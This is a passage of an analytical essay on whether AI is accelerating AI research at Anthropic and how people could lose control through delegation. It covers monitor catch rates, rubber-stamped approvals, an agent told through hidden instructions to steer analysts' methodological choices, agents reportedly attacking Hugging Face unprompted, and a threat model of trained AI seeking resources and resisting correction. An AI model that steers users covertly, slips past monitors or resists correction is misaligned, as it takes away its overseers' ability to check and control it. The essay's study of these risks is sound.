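In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. One could argue that from the public models alone. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

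A combination of a one-time jump and a steeper slope is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit quite well. In the first year, this combination looks almost the same as a steeper slope alone. If the index used to rise 15 points a year, it would rise about 29 points with either a slope 1.9 times the earlier one or a slope 1.63 times the earlier one plus a jump of four or five points. In the second year, the combination would add only about 24 points because there is no jump.

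### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation other than AI. It thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's overall speed-up is 2x, AI's share is the increase from 1x to about 1.8x.

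The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

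*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with RL. Nobody credited this to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly, but not until late 2025. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from RL a year later, and its agents had little to do with it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when other developers are included, which also fits because some of them would have sped up before October 2025.

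METR's finding on compute counts against the simplest version of this story, in which Anthropic suddenly used much more compute for training. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to RL, or learned to use RL better. METR saw compute figures for each kind of training, so its staff could probably have noticed a large shift, but outsiders can't check this. METR also accepts much of the rival explanation for late 2025, and the disagreement is mainly about why progress has stayed fast since then. AI probably sped up Anthropic's research somewhat, but the public evidence isn't enough to establish the 80% figure.

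### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says the redacted evidence also included METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. One employee preferred an explanation based on a factor other than AI, but the published text redacts what that factor was.

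Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors could use a description of which methods sped up its research. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

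METR kept control of its conclusions and could report where a redaction mattered. It takes donations but no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). These arrangements make it unlikely that Anthropic dictated the findings. They offer less protection against honest mistakes, because other researchers haven't seen the evidence and can't reanalyze it.

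### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

AECI measures performance on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and RL also works best on such tasks. If Anthropic has become better at training models for benchmarks or similar tasks, AECI will rise faster even if the models' usefulness in open-ended work does not. METR lists such overfitting among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

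In an internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic did not begin training models 52 times as fast, because the test starts from code with plenty of room for improvement, while engineers have already optimized the code the company uses. Someone also has to decide what to train, which the test doesn't measure.

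Some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond well-specified tasks. Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Still, even a loosely specified coding task ends in a program that someone can run. Models did poorly on TASTE at choosing between research proposals, a kind of judgment that AECI barely measures.

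This limits what the doubling implies about superintelligence more than what it implies about AI speeding up AI research. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, so AI that improves only at well-specified tasks could still speed up a good part of it. METR's interviews are consistent with this. They indicated that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

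### Anthropic's own warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as requiring that progress be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause. The policy therefore gives a speed-up of exactly 2 more weight than the data can justify, since nobody can distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

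According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it wrote that an overall speed-up above 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report and concluded that the public version understated the speed-up.

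METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company already has.

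The episode is better evidence about oversight than about speed. The public and private estimates were close, and either could be right. But outsiders learned of the difference almost three months later, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in. If AI development keeps getting faster, more progress will happen during a delay of that length.

### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic also measures automation directly by grading its AI research and development work from AL0 to AL5, with higher levels for work that depends more on Claude and less on people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

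Claude did most of the rating, and a model might overrate its own part in a project or take credit for an idea that a researcher had already suggested in conversation. But a constant bias wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. For bias to produce that rise, the rating standard or the kind of work that Anthropic gave Claude would also have had to change.

The 26% figure, even if perfectly accurate, does not measure how much Claude speeds up research. Suppose people used to do all the work, and Claude takes over 26% of it without using any human time. If the staff spend the time they save on more work of the same mix, they get 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as much done. But if the staff still finish 100 projects a month and Claude adds 35 that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude's share is again 26% (35 out of 135), yet research may be hardly any faster. The share also leaves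 out Claude's help on work that people lead. A company where Claude leads nothing could still be three times as fast if Claude makes every researcher three times as productive.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the automation figures and projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-curve through the same two points reaches it in early 2027. The last 10% could take longer than either curve implies if it contains the judgments that are hardest to automate.

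### Lines of code

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to a securities filing in October, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude accounted for over 90% of the code contributed in September.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) works out what it could mean. If a fraction β of a researcher's time used to go to coding, code output has grown by a factor M and other work has not sped up, a simple economic model gives

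researcher speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the researcher becomes 2.8 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up less, because it also needs computing power for experiments. To account for this, Kwa raises the researcher speed-up to the power 0.55, an estimate from Greenblatt, and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

So an eightfold increase in code could be worth less than a doubling of progress even if the new lines were as useful as the old ones, and they probably aren't. Kwa notes that in METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. At METR itself, people now generate tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Even if AI cuts the time to make such a diagram from a day to ten minutes, that adds little to progress, because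 nobody needed the diagram.

The weakness of the measure is clearer with the 45-fold figure, for which the same formulas give an overall speed-up of 2.8, well above METR's estimate. To get AI's share of that estimate, about 1.8, code output would have to be about 8.5 times the old level. On these assumptions, roughly four out of five lines add nothing. The formula also becomes less dependable as M grows. Over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, it gives a researcher speed-up of 2.75 to 2.91 with M = 8, but 3.7 to 12 with M = 45.

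Employees' own estimates are not much more reliable. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October 2026. METR gave these polls little weight. In its early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about the same amount. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most tended to drop out of the experiment.

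In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company for relying on this kind of evidence. It found that the staff survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answers too coarse. METR (2026) also distinguishes speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, from value, meaning how much more useful work gets done. Even when people estimate their time correctly, the gain in speed can be much larger than the gain in value if they use AI for the tasks it does quickly.

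### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of the company's production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more compute and organizational investment.

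In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement, which came less than two months before.

Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making it faster. In the growth model of the previous section, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. If that effort has to double, and the lab doubles it with AI instead of new staff, AI supplies half of all the effort and the index still rises in a straight line. The gains in November may also have come from models too new for the October figures, and a chief executive has reasons to describe the company's methods as powerful.

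The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is harder to explain. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research. It may also have had fewer staff relative to its computing power, in which case extra AI labor would help it more. Or the two companies may be getting similar help from AI, and Anthropic's index rose faster because the company was late to benefit from RL. Only this last explanation would make Anthropic's acceleration a temporary catch-up. Each company uses its own index, and METR hasn't examined Google DeepMind as it did Anthropic, so it isn't possible to tell from the public figures which explanation is right.

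The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast a lab is progressing. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and DeepMind, but only Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace.

### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that a doubling is much more alarming than it sounds. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

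Cotra begins by estimating how much AI must be helping researchers. Capability depends on training compute and software, and AI has not made compute grow faster, so the whole acceleration has to come from software. The yearly growth factors from Genewein and colleagues, 3.75 for compute and 3 for software, allow a rough check. In base-10 logarithms, these are 0.57 and 0.48, which add up to 1.05. If compute grows as before, doubling the total to 2.10 requires software to contribute 1.53, or about 3.2 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

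Better software takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so research effort is √(experimental compute × labor). With compute fixed, doubling or tripling effort requires labor to become four to nine times as productive. Months of fast progress have also used up easy discoveries sooner. She therefore guesses that labor is now about 10 times as productive.

Cotra notes that this fits the staff's own figure of 12, but that poll is too weak to confirm it. The result also depends on the overall speed-up assumed. If it is 1.4, as when METR included other developers, the same steps give a labor gain of about 3.5. Kwa's formula gives 3.5 even for an overall speed-up of 2, because it doesn't treat training compute as a separate contribution. A tenfold gain in labor is possible, but it is an inference from a simple model, not a METR measurement.

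The more important assumption is that the speed-up compounds, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research further. The table uses invented numbers, starting from twice the old pace, to show how much the result depends on the details. The second row, for example, assumes that each doubling of speed requires as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years.

| Progress needed for each doubling of speed, in years at the old pace | Next doubling | Second | Third | All further doublings |
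|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each time | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Within 12 months |
| 2 each time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | Within 24 months |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Never finished |

Reaching superintelligence within a year would require roughly the growth in the top row. Anthropic's past year is closer to the second row, since the company made two years' worth of progress while its pace roughly doubled. In the third row, improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of speed takes twice as much progress as the last. Speed still doubles every year, which would be extraordinary, but the doublings don't come any faster.

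The index doesn't yet show any compounding. METR's main result compares two straight lines, the old slope and a steeper one since October 2025. If AI's help had been compounding all year, the second line should bend upward. dprkay suspects that it does, with a speed-up of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and 2 only recently, but the margins of error are too wide to tell. Cotra's reasoning offers a less alarming explanation for a straight line. She points out that discoveries get harder, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the faster pace. If AI's help has risen steeply since late 2025 and the speed-up has stayed at 2, harder discoveries are offsetting most of the benefit.

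A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the compounding. Cotra's square-root formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 1. If σ is lower, limited compute puts a ceiling on research effort. METR's finding is some evidence that Anthropic hasn't hit that ceiling, if AI did cause the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the strongest support for Cotra's forecast, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for it.

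An explosion in AECI would not necessarily indicate superintelligence, because no score on the index corresponds to superintelligence and the index leaves out most work that nobody can grade. AI could rapidly master every well-specified task in AI research and still need people to choose what to study. Cotra's forecast depends on AI either learning to make that choice as it gains the other skills or quickly discovering how to train for it.

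The forecast makes a prediction that METR could test if Anthropic gives it access again. In the top row of the table, Anthropic would be progressing at four times its old pace by about May 2027. The old pace was 15 points a year, so AECI would then be rising at 60 points a year, about double its present rate, which would be hard to mistake for noise.

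## How people could lose decisions by delegating them

If AI research speeds up as Cotra expects, people will have less time to study each new system before the next one replaces it. Claim 4, that people lose effective control of decisions, requires more than this, and the most ordinary further step would be delegation. AI does what its users ask, organizations give it more work because it does the work well, and eventually nobody can check it or manage without it. This can happen even if no system ever resists its overseers (the next section covers systems that might).

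### Authority without control

Formal authority is the recognized right to make or veto a decision, and people can keep it long after they have lost effective control. A minister who signs 300 letters a day has formal authority over all of them but may have read only ten.

Signing unread letters isn't necessarily a loss of control. If the minister chose the staff, told them what policy to follow and can pull out any letter and rewrite it, she has only delegated the writing. Four tests help to tell delegation from loss:

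1. Can people understand the decision well enough to notice when it is wrong?
2. Can they act before it takes effect, or while they can still undo the damage?
3. Can they refuse the system's advice at a cost they can bear?
4. Could they take the task back later and do it acceptably themselves?

People as a whole lose control of a kind of decision only when nobody who can intervene passes the tests. Few patients can judge a surgeon's decisions, but other surgeons can, and they can stop a bad surgeon from operating.

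### A hospital that approves 97% of proposals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system in a hospital makes 2,000 proposals a day about drug doses, scans and discharges. Each one needs a doctor's approval, and the doctors approve 97%. That rate alone doesn't show whether they are checking the proposals or rubber-stamping them. Say 40 of the day's proposals are wrong and the doctors reject 60. If those 60 include 36 of the 40 errors, the doctors are excellent reviewers. If they reject proposals more or less at random, they catch about one error a day (3% of 40). The hospital could find out which is true by inserting some proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the doctors reject.

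The second test is whether the doctors have enough time to review each proposal. Ten doctors reviewing 2,000 proposals over an eight-hour day have 2.4 minutes for each. If the system becomes cheap enough to make 20,000 proposals a day, they have 14 seconds, which is enough to spot a dose ten times too large but not to reread a patient's history. Hiring more doctors would help with the volume, but not with decisions that must be made faster than a person can review them, such as changing a ventilator setting within a second. For those decisions, the doctors can only set limits in advance and switch the machine off if it goes wrong.

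The third test gets harder to pass as the system improves. A doctor who overrules the system has to write a justification and falls behind on her next cases. If the patient then dies, the family's lawyer will ask why she ignored the system, whereas a doctor who followed it faces fewer questions. Doctors can also have a good reason to defer. If the system is right in 95% of disagreements and doctors can't identify the other 5%, overruling it harms patients, so the hospital would have a veto that it couldn't responsibly use.

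The fourth test depends on staff turnover. If 10% of the doctors leave each year and their replacements have only ever worked with the system, then after seven years fewer than half the doctors will have practiced without it, and after 20 years only about one in eight will have. The hospital could make everyone work without the system one day a month. That would cost money, and some patients would get worse treatment if the system is better than the doctors.

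### Checking an agent's commands

Anthropic ran almost exactly the experiment the hospital needs. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask many users for permission before it ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a program called a classifier would check commands by default instead. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the evidence behind the change in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*.

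Users had approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. To test how well people screen these requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through, the text of one request changed to an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after more than 50 requests.

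Keeping the testers as a second check would have added very little, because they caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Human review is most useful on the cases that a machine gets wrong, and the testers did even worse on those than they did on average.

People in the experiment may have been less careful than people with their own files at stake, since nothing dangerous would really run. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its users less. It had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting a company's live database records, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's, but some of it may come from the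 kind of work people were doing, because they chose which mode to use.

These results are strong evidence that approving each step can leave people with formal authority but hardly any control, though they are not evidence that people can't control agents at all. According to 华尔街见闻, the users who approved 97% of single commands rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting. Users see a plan once, it is written in ordinary language, and it concerns something they want, so it is far easier to judge than the fiftieth command in an hour. People might have more effective control than before if they stopped approving single commands and kept reviewing plans.

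### Advice on questions with no right answer

Dangerous commands are easy to recognize, but experts often have to choose between two reasonable options. They are supposed to make those choices themselves when an agent does the rest of the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether they do.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people whose work involves using data to identify causes. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyze whether an advice program had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the program. The analysis required four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten,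 ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that answer and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant that it had no influence. Those who had already taken the other side often switched. The coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

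The agent also favored one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random. This shifted the analysts' recommendations by only 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). So the agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mostly through the earlier technical decisions. A manager who delegates those decisions and makes only the final one may therefore have little control over the conclusion.

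KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. The effect on the four decisions is too large for this to matter much. The 82% figure is less reliable because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

A confident human colleague might have swayed the analysts as much, which would make the 86% less alarming. The analysts also lost nothing by agreeing, because both answers were defensible. They had time to think and were free to refuse, so they passed at least the second and third tests but didn't use the control they had.

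Asking a model for advice stops being like asking a colleague when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 analysts each get advice from a different colleague. If half of the colleagues prefer one method and half the other, about 500 analysts will choose each. If all 1,000 consult one model that leans toward the first method, about 860 will choose it. Each analyst has acted reasonably, but the whole field now shares one model's habits, and most of its members believe they decided for themselves. This only requires the model to have leanings, whether or not anyone chose them.

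### Thirty thousand agents at work

AI companies delegate more to agents than most organizations do. Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post that also gave Claude's share of the company's research. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now pass dozens of tasks on to other agents, and that AI could end up making the more consequential decisions, such as where research should go next.

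Park (2026) summarizes the figures for August 2026 in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone. Automatic monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

People can't review everything the 30,000 agents do. If each agent took one action a minute around the clock, together they would take about 1.3 billion actions in a 30-day month. Someone who works 160 hours a month and spends one minute on each action can review 9,600.

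| What people review | Actions a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1.3 billion | 135,000 |
| A random one in 100,000 | 13,000 | 1.4 |
| Every action the monitors block | 26,000 | 2.7 |

Random sampling makes the job small because a sample's accuracy depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of actions. If 1% of the actions were faulty, a sample of 13,000 would contain about 130 faulty ones, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But sampling is nearly useless for finding rare disasters. If 100 of the 1.3 billion actions were catastrophic, the sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

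Automatic monitors examine every action, so they can look for rare disasters, but they can also miss some. If they caught 89% of those 100 actions, the rate that the Claude Code classifier managed, they would miss 11 disasters a month, and no human reviewer would see them. Complete coverage alone is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, as is a hospital's approval rate. Park writes that to judge the monitors, outsiders would need to know the share of known misbehavior that the monitors detect and how they hold up when independent testers try to get past them.

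On the same assumptions, people at Anthropic look at fewer than 1% of the blocked actions, even if all of their roughly 50 weekly reviews are of blocked actions. That isn't necessarily negligent, since most blocks may be trivial. But people now oversee the monitors instead of overseeing the agents directly, so the four tests apply to the monitors: whether anyone understands what the monitors miss, can correct them quickly, can tolerate shutting down the agents when the monitors fail, and could replace the monitors.

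Anthropic admitted in a later post, quoted by Gizmodo, that its use of agents had outgrown traditional ways of limiting access and monitoring. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's software work. This puts pressure on the reviewers. If agents write ten times as much code and reviewers approve it no faster, the company has paid for code it can't use, and the easiest remedy is to review less of it.

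### Piper on the companies' plans

Piper thinks the AI companies have accepted this outcome in advance. She argues that even after agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, the companies plan to automate AI development rather than increase human oversight of the next models. Automation leaves less and less of the development for people to oversee. There isn't enough human attention to follow all the agents the companies want to put to work.

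She describes the job of someone who will run AI research after this change, when hundreds of thousands of agents do the work. The manager reads an AI-written report on the next model, and another arrives almost before the manager has finished the first. The manager may read that two years' work took two weeks, and has no independent way to check. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

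The companies announced the automation, but Piper inferred the loss of oversight. Her inference is sound if oversight means people following the work. In the imagined company with 30,000 agents, tripling the number of agents with the same reviewers would cut human attention per action to a third. If automatic checks also count, oversight could increase even as human attention fell. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of Anthropic's research in August, but Anthropic rated none of it as fully autonomous, so people still had a part in nearly all of it. Piper is concerned about where that leads. The manager in her example already fails the first of the four tests, because the only available account of the work comes from the systems that did it.

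She is probably right that delegation matters more at AI companies than elsewhere. If a hospital delegates too much, people can find the mistake by comparing it with another hospital. An AI company that misjudges one model may use that model to build the next one and to write the report on that work.

### Why careful organizations might lose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight, even because they see these risks, will lose to those that don't, because AI will make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies.

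Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI decide and grows 10% a year, while the other has people check everything and grows 5%. After 20 years the careful company's share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to 28%. This could happen without anyone in either company wanting less human control, as long as customers and investors preferred the cheaper or faster company.

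The result changes if mistakes are expensive. If the first company, without human checks, has a 10% chance each year of a disaster that destroys half its business, its average growth drops to 4.5% (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045), slightly below the careful company's. Competition therefore penalizes oversight only where the checks cost a company more than the mistakes would. That is most likely where someone else pays for the mistakes, or where they take years to show up. It also becomes more likely as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch.

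Competition also erodes expertise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which can happen years before the AI is good enough. A student who expects machines to read X-rays has little reason to spend a decade learning to do it. The resulting shortage of radiologists then becomes a reason to use the machines.

Using AI may also weaken the skills of people who already have the job. When Anthropic introduced a trial with software developers, it cited research in which people who used AI help became less engaged with their work and put less effort into it. Anthropic said it was unclear whether this keeps them from building skills or understanding the systems they make. If it does, an organization could fail the fourth test even if it keeps all its employees.

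### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They call the result gradual disempowerment, which requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor an AI that seizes power. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, and ask what keeps it that way.

People influence governments and the economy partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy something. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them. A government that lives on taxes from workers needs them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues believe this second kind of influence matters a great deal and is easy to overlook, because no society has ever been without it.

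AI could remove the influence people have because governments and employers need their work. If machines do most of the work, a government can live on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to care what its citizens want. Strikes stop working when an employer can replace the strikers. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive products, AI will pursue that reward more efficiently than people did. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.

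People could lose influence while getting richer. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of US economic output. If the economy grew tenfold and consumers spent twice as much as before, they would be better off, but their spending would fall to 14% of output. Businesses would then have less reason to produce what consumers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

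The weakest step in the argument is from being economically unnecessary to being powerless. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence in most democracies, because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retirees live in a society that still depends on other people. A government that stopped counting pensioners' votes would need the cooperation of human police, soldiers and tax officials. It is hard to know whether votes and property would still give people influence without this dependence, since there is no precedent. The argument shows how people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, but it gives no good way to estimate how likely that is.

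Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes the problem worse. Real societies also have loops that work against a trend, because people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organize and fight back. A society that slid toward catastrophe without serious opposition would be very unlike the ones historians study. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

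There is already some resistance of this kind, such as local opposition to data centers. But data centers are easy to see. People are less likely to organize against a change they can't see, and most of the analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't mention the agent that had shaped their conclusions. Kulveit and colleagues also partly anticipate the objection, arguing that when people try to use the state to protect their economic power, companies will be using their growing wealth to influence it.

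Jedlička concludes that the future could take many paths besides a steady decline, some of them violent, but doesn't conclude that people will stay in control. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the worst disruption might come from fear of advanced AI, before the AI arrives.

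### Whether adoption will be slow enough

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that people will keep control. It separates what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors after the motors worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI. They also think companies have good commercial reasons not to release AI they can't control, as in the example where disasters cost more than the checks.

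The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this claim, because it isn't about ability. Evidence of how people use coding agents is more relevant. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that roughly 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. People mostly decided what to build, and the agent decided how to build it. This fits the prediction that people will direct the work and machines will carry it out.

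The trial with the analysts makes this less reassuring. People also set the goal and made the recommendation there, but the agent's advice on how to do the analysis largely determined what they recommended. Deciding "what" guarantees control only if the "how" doesn't determine the outcome. It usually doesn't when an agent builds a website, because the customer can look at the result and ask for changes, but the choice of method can determine whether a study finds that a policy works.

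Adoption is also fast in some fields, such as software. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled within months, according to Anthropic, and Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Software may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy because it has few regulations, its results are easy to test, and its workers like new tools. Hospitals and ministries should take much longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The most important exception is AI research, which is largely software work and has hardly any of the obstacles they describe.

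Slow adoption would help a great deal, because institutions could learn from early failures before they depended on the technology. It wouldn't remove the pressure to delegate, but if a careful company were falling behind its competitors by a few percent a year, the company would have more time to find a remedy.

### Handing over on purpose

So far nobody has chosen to give up control, but some people in San Francisco would. Teslo calls their view "handoverism": humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. She discusses an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander describes several versions. As she reads him, he prefers the one in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, meaning that it pursues what is good for them, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

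Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity agreed to one. People would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilization. She adds that the people who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on society, so a handover isn't likely just because many of them expect it.

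The argument for handing decisions to AI is the hospital's third test on a larger scale. If AI judges better than people about everything, people make things worse whenever they overrule it, and insisting on human control means accepting avoidable deaths for the sake of a principle. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live has a reason to accept this argument.

But the hospital has two advantages that humanity would lack. It can try the system for a year and compare its death rate with that of other hospitals, while humanity has only one world and so could not make such a comparison. Nearly all the hospital's patients also share a goal, which is to recover. People disagree about how the world should be arranged, so an AI could be better than anyone at reaching goals and still have no neutral way to decide whose goals to pursue. Letting it act "as it sees fit" would leave that decision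 to the AI as well.

A reversible handover would answer part of Teslo's objection, because people who can take back the power to decide have only delegated it. But they would have to stay able to govern without the AI, which means training officials, judges and engineers for work that a better system already does. The longer the AI governed well, the harder it would be to persuade anyone to pay for the training.

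## Why trained systems might pursue goals nobody chose

People may hand decisions to AI, gradually or on purpose, expecting it to do what they ask. They could also lose control because the AI works against them. The usual argument for this has four steps. Developers train a system on a score that doesn't quite measure what they want. The system learns behavior that earns a high score without doing the task. With enough training, this behavior develops into a lasting goal. The system then gathers resources and resists correction, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference.

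Researchers have observed the first two steps many times. Evidence for the third is partial and comes mostly from small or artificial experiments. The fourth is mainly an inference, although some incidents in 2026 look like small versions of it.

### Winning the score without doing the task

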